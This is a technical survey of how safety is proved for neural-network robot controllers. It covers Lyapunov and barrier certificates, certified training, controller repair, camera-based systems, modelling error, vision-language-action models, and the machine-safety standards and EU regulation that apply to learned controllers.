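A Lyapunov function V is evidence that a system settles at a target state, such as a quadrotor hovering at a given point. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every run, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. In discrete time the condition is V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(now), for some κ between 0 and 1. In continuous time the rate of change of V must be at most −κV, for some positive κ.

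For the system x' = 0.5x from the discussion of reachable sets, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the condition holds with κ = 0.75. Checking this requires analyzing only one step. The tool's approximation errors can still make that check fail, but they can't build up over multiple steps.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system returns to the target. To certify part of it, an engineer picks a threshold ρ and proves that V falls at every state where V is below ρ. Since V only falls, the state can't leave this region. This proves safety only if the region contains no unsafe states. If it contains a wall, the quadrotor may hit the wall while returning to its hovering point.

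A steady wind can keep a quadrotor from settling exactly at the target. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) therefore require V to decrease even under the worst disturbance of a limited size, everywhere except in a small ball around the target. The robot then ends up near the target and stays there. If the disturbances are random, a certificate can instead bound the probability of reaching the target, as in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025).

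### Checking a curved region with boxes

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes of states, but certificate conditions apply to regions with curved edges, such as h ≥ 0. Proving the condition over a whole box around the region would often fail even for a valid certificate, because it needn't hold outside the region. Li and colleagues therefore restate the problem in their tutorial: at every state in the box, either the condition holds or h is negative. The tool bounds both expressions on each part of the box and splits the parts it can't settle (branch-and-bound).

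For the braking robot in continuous time, with α = 15, the either/or statement is "the rate of change of h plus 15h is at least zero, or h is below zero". The table covers three parts of the box, all with speeds from 1.6 to 1.8 m/s.

| Distance | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 m | Drives on, except at exactly 1.0 m | h is at least 0.19, so the sum is at least −1.8 + 2.85 = 1.05: condition holds |
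| 0.1 to 0.2 m | Brakes | h is at most −0.44: outside the region |
| 0.6 to 0.8 m | Brakes | h lies between −0.21 and 0.16: split and try again |

Splitting into smaller pieces can't complete the proof for the last case, because h stays exactly constant during braking. The condition therefore has no slack on the curve h = 0, and some piece always straddles that curve. A slightly more cautious function, h = d − v²/3.8, is based on a weaker brake than the robot has. At these speeds it rises at 0.08 m/s or more during braking, so small enough pieces pass. The slack shrinks to zero as the robot comes to a standstill, so states near standstill need a separate argument.

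Lyapunov functions have the same difficulty near the target, where V and its rate of change both approach zero. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove that every run starting in the larger region enters the small one within a finite time and stays there. The tool must also show that the robot can't leave the box, since the condition has been checked only inside it. In discrete time it checks that the next state is still in the box, and in continuous time that the motion never points outwards at the relevant parts of the box's surface.

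### Two controllers for one task

The controller affects how hard a proof is. The ARCH competition's navigation benchmark measures this with two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A simple wheeled robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region around (0, 0) after 6 s. One network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the parameters using individual states. The other was trained on sets of states, so each update accounts for everything the robot might do within a small range of uncertainty.

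| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No reported result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA could prove the ordinary controller safe only by repeatedly splitting the problem. Both networks meet the requirement, so the 180-fold difference in CORA's running time reflects how hard each network is to analyse, not how safe it is. These reachability proofs cover only 6 s, but the same idea applies to certificates for unlimited time.

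### Training the controller and the certificate together

For the braking robot, a person can write down a good h from the stopping distance. Wei and colleagues describe automatic construction of Lyapunov functions for general nonlinear systems as an open problem. One approach is to make V a second neural network and train it alongside the controller. Training on sampled states doesn't ensure that the condition holds between them, so researchers use a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis:

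1. Train a controller and a candidate certificate.
2. Search for states where the condition fails.
3. Add these states to the training data, retrain both networks and search again.
4. When the search finds no more failures, run a verifier to obtain a proof.

For the braking robot at 3 m/s, the search would find a failure at a distance such as 2.25 m. Retraining would make the network brake there, and the next search would find a failure slightly farther out. This cycle would repeat until the network braked at every reading of 2.55 m or less.

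The loop works best when the first controller is nearly right, because otherwise counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier stage that estimates the region of attraction. The method shapes V so that it approaches 1 at the region's edge, then trains on states from inside the current estimate and from near its edge. Training only on outside states could make the region collapse towards the target, and training only on inside states would not push it to grow. The method also widens the training box to include every state that successful runs pass through.

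The certified regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those from earlier methods. On the systems that Li and colleagues could formally verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general constraint solver for nonlinear formulas. That gain comes from both the training and the verifier, which they extended to handle the slopes of V.

A controller can pass at every point the search tries and still be slow to verify, because the verifier computes bounds over boxes, and these may be loose even when every point inside a box passes. Certified training addresses this by making the verifier's bound part of the training objective. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divide the state space into boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjust both networks to push these bounds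 below zero. Ordinary gradient-based training can do this because the bounds change smoothly enough with the networks' parameters. If a box remains unproved, they split it in two along the direction that reduces the training loss most. After training, the verifier starts from these boxes instead of the whole region.

The table shows some of the more demanding results. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, so it usually has six state variables: two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change. The cruise-control result comes from the repair method described below.

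| System | State variables | Time | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor, state known exactly | Usually 6 | 49 s, previously 1.1 hours | 16 times larger than before |
| Planar quadrotor, state estimated from sensors | True state plus estimation errors | 0.8 hours, previously 8.9 hours | 164 times larger than before |
| Cruise control | 2 | 19 s, including repair | About 96% of the states in range where braking can prevent a collision |

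The quadrotor times cover only the final verification, not training, which now does much of the splitting. The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. Li and colleagues' tutorial reports a fivefold advantage for certified training over the counterexample loop on a planar quadrotor, well below the factors of 80 and 11 in the table.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If a finished controller fails verification, retraining it may introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the parts of the controller that block the proof. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and issue one fixed command in each. These controllers can still be trained with gradient-based methods, and they run as circuits of small lookup tables.

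ReachECO computes reachable sets forwards until one includes a potentially unsafe step. Changing the command then may be too late, as with a car that is already going too fast to stop, so the method works backwards to an earlier step where a different command leaves a safe way to continue. It collects the changes needed for all the failures, looks for one set of commands that satisfies them all, and resumes the forward analysis.

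If every state the robot can reach at the next step is already in the current set, the robot can never leave that set. The set then serves as a barrier function, and the proof covers unlimited time. Kresse and colleagues proved this for five cruise-control networks that follow a car driving at constant speed. The problem closely resembles that of the braking robot. Some combinations of distance and closing speed are "losing" states, from which even full braking can't prevent a collision, as when d − v²/4 is negative for the robot.

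When the researchers supplied the losing states in advance, ReachECO took 2 s on average to verify and repair a controller, and changed 8% of its behaviour. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures also led to a proof, but took 25 s and changed 97% of its behaviour. When ReachECO had to find the losing states itself, with full braking as its only repair, it took 19 s. A competing method that fine-tuned the controllers without knowing the losing states produced none that was safe in every simulated test.

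In another experiment, a small simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000 trials, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO obtained a proof after changing 39 cells in 42 s. Simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault, which 1,000 trials could easily miss, or the over-approximation may have produced a false alarm. The repair makes the proof possible in either case, so the assessor doesn't have to determine which occurred.

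Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, up to the moment of docking. In the controller with the most unsafe steps in simulation, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. These were their own cell-based controllers, so the ARCH docking network remains unproved.

### What the proof costs

Making a controller easier to verify can make it worse at its job. Once retrained for 3 m/s, the braking robot brakes at 2.55 m at every speed, because its network receives only the distance. At 0.5 m/s it would stop about 2.5 m short of the obstacle, which is useless if it has to inspect the obstacle up close. Giving the network the speed as a second input would avoid this but add a dimension to the proof. Wei and colleagues limit how sharply their networks' outputs can change, which gives tighter bounds but reduces the range of behaviours the networks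 can learn.

Training a controller to be provable doesn't necessarily lower its reward. The repaired cruise controllers earned an average reward of 3,861, up from 2,434, probably because the originals lost reward through collisions. This comparison is more informative than a verification time alone, and an assessor should ask for one whenever a developer has used such training.

Certified regions can also be too small to be useful. Shi and colleagues warn that training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V large almost everywhere, so that hardly any state falls below the threshold. To prevent this, they add a term to the objective that rewards a large region. With six state variables, even a region with 16 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. Li and colleagues' two-stage method certified less than 1% of the final training box for a pole balanced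 on a cart. An operator has to compare the region with the states in which the robot will start.

These results all concern systems with few state variables. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge, and *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction* reports that generating training data and verification both require much more computation as the number of dimensions increases.

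A proof for unlimited time also holds only as long as the equations remain true. If wear may reduce the braking robot's deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the assessor must use h = d − v²/3, which lowers the highest certified speed to just under 1.6 m/s.

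## What happens to a proof when the robot sees through a camera or the model is wrong?

Nearly all the closed-loop proofs so far concern controllers that receive a few exact numbers, such as a distance and a speed. Many robots have a camera instead. Suppose the braking robot's network received an image in place of a distance. To prove that the robot brakes whenever it is within 1 m of the obstacle, a verifier would need the set of all images the camera could produce at that range. That set depends on sunlight, shadows, dirt on the lens and whatever stands behind the obstacle, and no equation describes it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a rule requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 m ahead. A verifier can't check this rule because nobody can define the set of such images mathematically.

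A verifier can handle a box around one photograph, meaning the set of images in which each pixel may be slightly lighter or darker. But as Estornell and colleagues point out, turning the camera slightly can change every pixel. A box wide enough to include the turned image would also include countless images that no camera would produce. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer called formal verification with natural images intractable in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), and instead searched for likely sequences of image disturbances that make a taxiing aircraft fail. Researchers have since found ways to replace the camera with something a verifier can analyse, but each replacement adds an assumption to the proof.

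### A generator in place of the camera

A standard example is a simulated Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. A small network from the TaxiNet family receives a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed formula, −0.74p − 0.44θ, turns these estimates into a steering angle.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic runway images. The generator receives p, θ and two other numbers that stand for whatever else changes the image, such as the aircraft's position between two dashes of the centre line. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels,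 and an ordinary verifier can bound its steering.

The generator had four hidden layers of 256 units. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells it could reach from each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position between the edges if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Cai and colleagues later tightened the analysis, which reduced the estimated size of this final region from 661 cells to 240.

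These results hold for the images the generator can produce. To test how well the generator covers the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each of the 10,000 training images, the closest image the generator could produce. An alternative generator did badly on this test because it produced only the gaps between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have ignored the dashes. All the training images came from one 200 m stretch of runway, so a good score is no evidence about another runway or wet tarmac.

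An assessor could also test the assumption through the controller's output, using real photographs taken from measured positions. For each photograph, the assessor checks whether the steering command lies within the range the verifier computed for that position. A command outside the range shows that the proof doesn't carry over to real images from that position, however realistic the generated images look.

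### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The controller receives a camera image and updates the braking command 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells.

The simplest analysis could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. After each step, it replaced the reachable states with all the cells they touched. The slow car moves at most 1.5 cm in a step, but this is enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The analysis therefore let the car advance a whole cell at every step until it hit the obstacle. Analysing up to three steps together before rounding to cells proved 2,669 cells safe.

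Slowing the controller to ten updates a second made the proof easier. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, but the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7%. A designer who wants a proof may therefore be tempted to choose a slightly less safe controller.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled every cell of the greyscale version. The method first simulates runs from each cell to look for collisions, then computes reachable sets forwards, then works backwards from the collision states, as in FABRIC. This analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, almost all of it on cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

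| Source of images | Analysis | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825, mostly not yet analysed |

Most of the collisions are unavoidable. According to the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting area.

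The world model in the last row is a small image-generating network with about 29,000 parameters. Its only extra input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so an assessor can tell which variation the proof covers. The proof holds for any height in that range, even if the height changes from image to image, but it does not cover rain, a different street or a dirty lens.

The world model's images were also more faithful. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.823 against unseen colour frames from the driving simulator, while the greyscale generator's images scored 0.449 against greyscale frames. The only version in which every cell was settled therefore relies on the less faithful images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either substitute to the camera.

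They also compared networks that estimate the distance from the image. In about ten hours of computing per network, they proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, but only ten for an attention network with 1.73 million. The attention network was much harder to verify, although it was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network.

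Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the extra inputs, so their world model produces only one image for each state. On a braking task and three simple control tasks, the bounds on the robustness value were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that has extra inputs. But the proof leaves out any change in lighting that the state doesn't determine. They also trained the world model to produce images that lead the controller to the same command as the real ones. The command is what matters in the loop, but this training ties the world model to one controller.

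### Geometry in place of the camera

For a simple scene, a person can write down how the image changes with the robot's state. Estornell and colleagues divide the image into objects and specify how each one moves. In Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms, the image of the first arm rotates with its joint angle, and the image of the second also shifts with the end of the first. If the first angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, a pixel near the tip may show either the arm or the background. The method bounds each pixel between two linear functions of the angle, combines the objects into one image, and passes these bounds through the controller and the plant's equations.

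The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. The method computed useful reachable sets for several steps on Acrobot, CartPole and a pendulum. The sets grew looser with each step, and usually with higher image resolution. Bounding the largest Acrobot images took 26 seconds.

Unlike a trained generator, this method guarantees that its bounds contain every image the scene model allows. The proof still depends on the scene model being right, including the background and how each object moves. An assessor could test this by photographing the arm at known angles and checking that every pixel lies within its bounds. A moving shadow would cause the scene model to fail this test. Estornell and colleagues say their approach suits simulated training environments and would need further guarantees for real-world use.

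### Bounds on the error of the estimate

If a network only estimates the robot's state from the image, a verifier doesn't have to model images. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the estimate equals the true state plus an error of limited size, and that the error always takes the worst value within its limits. The image network can be any size, because the method never analyses it.

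They applied this to the taxiing aircraft, which here responds less strongly to its distance from the centre line than in the formula above. They based the error limits on the network's mistakes on a test set of simulated runway images. An aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within limits that cover up to 99.68% of the recorded errors.

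This percentage is the share of errors that fall within the limits, not the probability that the aircraft is safe. If each image independently had a 0.32% chance of an error outside the limits, a 20-second run with one image a second would have about a 6% chance of containing at least one. Such an error may do no harm, but the proof would no longer cover that run. When the limits covered 99.7% of the errors, this controller could leave the runway, but other settings of the steering formula stayed safe. The analysis can therefore also help a designer choose a controller.

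In a second study, Lin and colleagues simulated a rover driving in the dark. The error in its position estimate grows by 0.1 m every second until it turns on its headlights. The controller was a neural network trained to imitate a conventional one. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's commands for every possible position estimate, then calculated how long the rover could safely drive without lights. For the conventional controller, simulating 10,000 random runs from each state still missed many unsafe states that the analysis identified.

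An assessor can test the error limits by comparing the network's estimates with an independent, more accurate measurement of position. The test needs images from the whole operating domain, because limits based on images from clear days may be too small at dusk.

### When the plant's equations are wrong

Even with a perfect camera model, a proof would still depend on how accurately the robot's motion is modeled. The equations that Akinwande and colleagues use include a term for disturbances to the motion, but they set it to zero in both of their tasks, even though a real brake's performance varies with load, floor, temperature and age.

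Suppose the braking robot weighs 40 kg and its brake applies 80 N, which gives the 2 m/s² assumed so far. With a 25 kg load, the same force slows it at only 1.23 m/s², and it needs 0.91 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. The robot may start braking as late as 0.85 m away, so it can hit the obstacle. On a slippery floor, grip limits the deceleration, and the load matters less because a heavier robot also presses harder on the floor. An assessor has to know whether brake force or grip sets the limit before extending a result from one load to another.

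To account for brake wear, the model can assume the weakest brake that the maintenance rules allow. Delay is harder to model because the robot's motion depends on earlier commands, which the model has to store as extra state variables. A delay of three control periods adds three variables for each motor, and more variables make reachability analysis harder.

### Conformance testing

Engineers can use recordings of the real robot to decide how much uncertainty the model needs. In conformance testing, they:

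1. record the robot's commands and measured states during a set of runs;
2. compare each measured state with the model's prediction from the state before;
3. widen the model's uncertainty until it covers every recorded run;
4. repeat the proof with the widened model.

For example, suppose the deceleration, measured over each tenth of a second in 20 braking runs, ranges from 1.7 to 2.1 m/s². The model must then allow any value in this range at any moment. With the weakest braking, the highest safe approach speed falls from 1.81 to 1.68 m/s.

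The last step is a proof about the widened model, but the claim that this model covers the robot rests on 20 runs. Even under the same conditions, the next run has about a 1 in 21 chance of containing the weakest braking so far, for the same reason as in conformal prediction. Runs recorded on a dry floor provide no evidence about braking on a wet one. More runs may reveal that the model is too narrow, but they can't prove that it covers everything the robot might do.

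The error limits in the taxiing study come from recordings in a similar way, but they leave out the largest errors. Conformance testing would require limits that cover every recorded error, and the original controller already fails when the limits cover 99.7% of them.

### Why contact is hard

Walking and grasping involve contacts that begin and end suddenly. A foot 1 mm above the floor carries no weight, but a moment later it may carry the robot's whole weight. Each foot can be in the air, sticking to the floor or sliding. With one contact point per foot, a four-legged robot has 3⁴ = 81 combinations of these states, each with its own equations. A hand that can touch an object at ten points has 59,049.

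Small uncertainties can then lead to very different outcomes. A gripper that presses on a 0.5 kg object with 7 N from each side can hold it if the friction coefficient is at least 0.35. If the assessor knows only that the coefficient lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the object may rise with the gripper or fall, and the tool has to follow both cases. The number of cases multiplies over a long task. Enclosing both cases in one convex set would add states in which the object hangs in the air between the gripper and the table.

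Some models replace the sudden contact with a stiff spring. This avoids the switch between equations, but with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a 1 mm uncertainty in foot height becomes a 100 N uncertainty in force, which is about the weight of a 10 kg robot.

Contact also makes conformance testing difficult. If a foot lands at 0.5 m/s and the model predicts the landing 10 ms too late, the predicted and measured speeds differ by 0.5 m/s during those 10 ms. If the model allowed an error this large at every moment, almost any robot would appear able to fall. The engineer has to model the floor height as uncertain instead, and the verification tool must then handle the change in contact.

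None of the 12 closed-loop benchmarks in the 2026 ARCH competition involves walking or grasping. The spacecraft-docking proofs by Kresse and colleagues cover the spacecraft only up to the moment of docking.

### What is proved about vision-language-action models?

VLAs combine all of these difficulties in networks far larger than any in the closed-loop proofs above.

| Network | Approximate size | Closed-loop proof |
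|---|---|---|
| Controllers in the 2026 ARCH competition | At most 1,000 neurons | Yes, for most benchmarks over a fixed period |
| Convolutional distance network for braking | 98,000 parameters | Yes, for 4,677 of 10,000 cells with generated images |
| Attention distance network for braking | 1.73 million parameters | Yes, for ten cells with generated images |
| SmolVLA | 450 million parameters | None for the whole model |
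| OpenVLA | 7 billion parameters | None for the whole model |

OpenVLA is about 4,000 times larger than the attention network. VNN-COMP has included a network with 138 million parameters, so size isn't the only obstacle. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of every image of a cluttered table and equations for every object the arm might touch. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes such policies useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

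In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore verify a small network placed after the large one. In one version, SmolVLA processes the image and the instruction and outputs 16 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A network with two layers of 32 units combines them with 11 laser distance readings and chooses the robot's movement. The safety rule has to hold for every possible combination of the 16 numbers, so the result doesn't depend on SmolVLA interpreting the scene correctly. Where the verifier can't certify the small network, a separate program checks its choices while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations with this arrangement in any of their test environments.

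The guarantee is probabilistic. With a chosen level of confidence, at most a small share of the certified inputs, measured by volume, breaks the rule. But a robot uses only a small part of that volume. If each of the 27 input variables stays within half of its range, the robot uses less than a hundred-millionth of the volume, so even a tiny share of rule-breaking inputs could include every input the robot encounters. The bound that Corsi and colleagues derive for the violation rate accounts for this, so it is informative only if the permitted share is extremely small.

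The verified rule also covers only single decisions, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close. As with the braking robot at 3 m/s, someone still has to show that obeying the rule prevents a collision. Other safeguards for VLAs provide less assurance, even when their names suggest a proof. The "runtime verification" in *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a large model's internal activity to judge proposed actions before the robot carries them out, but these judgements are predictions and can be wrong.

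A small verified network can enforce only rules about quantities its sensors measure. Laser distance readings may be enough to keep a mobile robot away from walls, but a network that relies on them can't tell a knife from a spoon, so it would not have stopped the arms in the RedVLA experiments from picking up the knife.

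## What do standards and laws ask of a learned controller?

Makers of commercial robots usually avoid having to certify a learned controller. The network chooses the robot's movements, but a separate, conventional safety system can slow or stop the robot whatever the network commands. Machine-safety standards were developed around such systems, so a safety certificate for an "AI robot" may cover the rest of the robot but not the learned controller.

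### How engineers certify a machine

Certification starts with a hazard analysis. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out the usual steps. The manufacturer defines what the machine is for and how people might misuse it, identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of harm, and decides which risks to reduce. The manufacturer must first try to eliminate hazards through design, then add guards or protective devices, and only then warn users about the remaining risk.

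A safety function is one that reduces such a risk and whose failure could increase it. For the braking robot, one could be "apply the brake when a scanner detects an obstacle in the danger zone". Under ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine control systems, the engineer then decides how reliable the function has to be based on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If a robot could seriously injure people who are often near it but can usually step aside, the function needs performance level d. If they can't step aside, the function needs level e.

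IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, similarly uses safety integrity levels (SILs). On both scales, each level corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures.

| Dangerous failures per million hours | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508, continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | Level a | |
| 3 to 10 | Level b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 | Level c | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | Level d | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Level e | SIL 3 |
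| 0.001 to 0.01 | | SIL 4 |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to work when needed. It leads to an accident only if a hazard arises before anyone notices the fault.

Engineers calculate these rates from data about components instead of running the robot for millions of hours. Suppose the scanner has 0.08 dangerous failures per million hours, the safety controller 0.01 and the brake circuit 0.20. Any one of them can disable the function, so the rates add up to 0.29. That is within level d and equals about one failure in 390 years of continuous operation. Redundancy makes such low rates possible. A single relay that fails dangerously once in 30 years has a rate of 3.8 per million hours, which is only level b. With two monitored relays, the second can still stop the robot when the first fails, and the monitoring prevents a restart until someone has repaired the fault.

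These calculations cover random hardware faults, such as a relay whose contacts stick. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in it causes the same error whenever the same conditions arise, so both standards control such faults mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write, review and test the software. A learned controller fits this scheme badly. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of the computer it runs on, but the network can drive the robot into a wall while that computer works perfectly. A reviewer also can't trace the network's parameters back to a written requirement.

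The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. It also mentions stress testing, but uses the term for overloading a system with work, not for searching for dangerous conditions. Its entry on artificial intelligence covers programs that correct faults by themselves, which it advises against at SIL 2 and above.

### A safety function around the controller

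At 3 m/s, the braking robot's network brakes too late to avoid a collision. Suppose the maker adds a safety scanner that applies the brake when an obstacle is within 2.65 m. This distance allows 2.25 m for stopping, 0.3 m for a reaction time of 0.1 s, and 0.1 m for measurement error. The robot now stops in time, although nobody has changed or analysed the network. If a person may be walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in machine safety, the scanner has to apply the brake at about 5.2 m.

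The developer can then retrain the policy without repeating the analysis of the safety function, provided that the load, top speed and other assumptions still hold. The drawback is that the robot has to slow down before it gets close to a wall so that the scanner can switch to a smaller zone, which needs to be only 0.21 m at 0.5 m/s.

Mantis Robotics' press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes a commercial product of this kind. The MR-1 arm lifts 5 kg, reaches 0.9 m and moves at up to 10 m/s without a fence. A built-in system detects objects within its range and adjusts the arm's speed. The company says SGS Fimko, a Finnish certifier, issued the certification and that all 47 of the arm's safety functions meet performance level d. It also claims the MR-1 is the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with such certification.

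The press release credits "Physical AI" with removing the trade-off between safety and speed, but it doesn't say that a neural network performs any of the certified functions, so the certification isn't evidence that a learned policy would choose safe movements. The performance level also applies to each function separately, so it isn't a failure rate for the whole arm.

The headline refers to ISO 10218, but the certification covers only Part 1, which concerns the robot itself. Part 2 concerns the finished installation, including the gripper and whatever it holds. An arm that is safe with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife, so whoever installs it still has to assess the task. A conventional safety function also protects only against hazards its sensors can detect. A scanner that stops an arm when people come close would not have kept the arms in the RedVLA experiments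 from knocking over cups.

### Standards for robots

The 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 specify the safety functions an industrial robot needs and how reliable these must be. Part 2 now includes guidance on human-robot contact that used to be in a separate document. Makers have to test functions such as stopping, but the standard does not require them to search for failures of a learned policy or prove anything about it.

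ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable aids and machines that carry people. That edition starts from hazards and protective measures, and has no special method for trained networks. ISO has since worked on a revision that covers service robots more generally.

For most of these robots, standing still is a safe state. A robot that has to balance may fall when it loses power, and ISO 25785-1 will address this danger. ZDNet Korea reported that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, described the project at a conference in early 2026. The standard will cover two-legged, four-legged and other balancing robots used in industry. The group writing it defined the scope by balance because the industry couldn't easily agree on what counts as a humanoid.

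ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They are trying to avoid overlap with ISO 13482 and with ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

This standard may matter more for learned controllers than existing standards do. A safety system can override a wheeled robot's network by cutting the power, but cutting the power to a walking robot may make it fall on somebody. People's safety then depends partly on the balance controller, which may be a learned policy. The committee will have to decide what evidence to require for such a controller.

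*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

### Standards for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) connects AI with functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 covers. It classifies a network by its role, from the most demanding case, where the network makes decisions within a safety function, to the least demanding, where other parts of the system separate and control it well enough that it can't affect safety. The braking robot's network belongs near the demanding end if it alone decides when to brake, and near the other end if an independent scanner can stop the robot.

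TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting its three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is entirely about how to select and use formal methods to prove properties of neural networks. These properties include stability, meaning that the output stays acceptable across a set of inputs, and reachability, so the standard covers both open-loop and closed-loop questions. It doesn't determine which robots need a proof.

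Two further documents cover self-driving vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. UL 4600, from the US standards body UL, requires developers to argue that an autonomous product is acceptably safe and to support the argument with evidence. Developers choose their own methods, and the standard sets no pass mark for safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants should show that a trained model is stable and remains robust under adverse conditions, and formal methods are one way to do so. The guidance leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue, so it doesn't yet cover many robot policies. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a more formal set of AI specifications for aviation.

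| Document | Status | Search for failures | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Current edition 2023 | Requires tests of safety functions, but no search | No requirement |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | Lists overload tests | Option, highly recommended at SIL 4 |
| ISO 10218 | Current edition 2025 | Requires tests of safety functions, but no search | No requirement |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision in preparation in 2025 | Requires tests of protective measures, but no search | No requirement |
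| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation | Undecided | Undecided |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Discusses simulated and physical tests | No requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in 2025 | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Not its subject | Main subject, for developers who choose to use it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Requires testing, but no single method | Option |
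| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023 | Requires evidence, but no single method | Option |
| EASA guidance | Second issue 2024, not binding | Expects checks under adverse conditions | Option |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its requirements are binding but general. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

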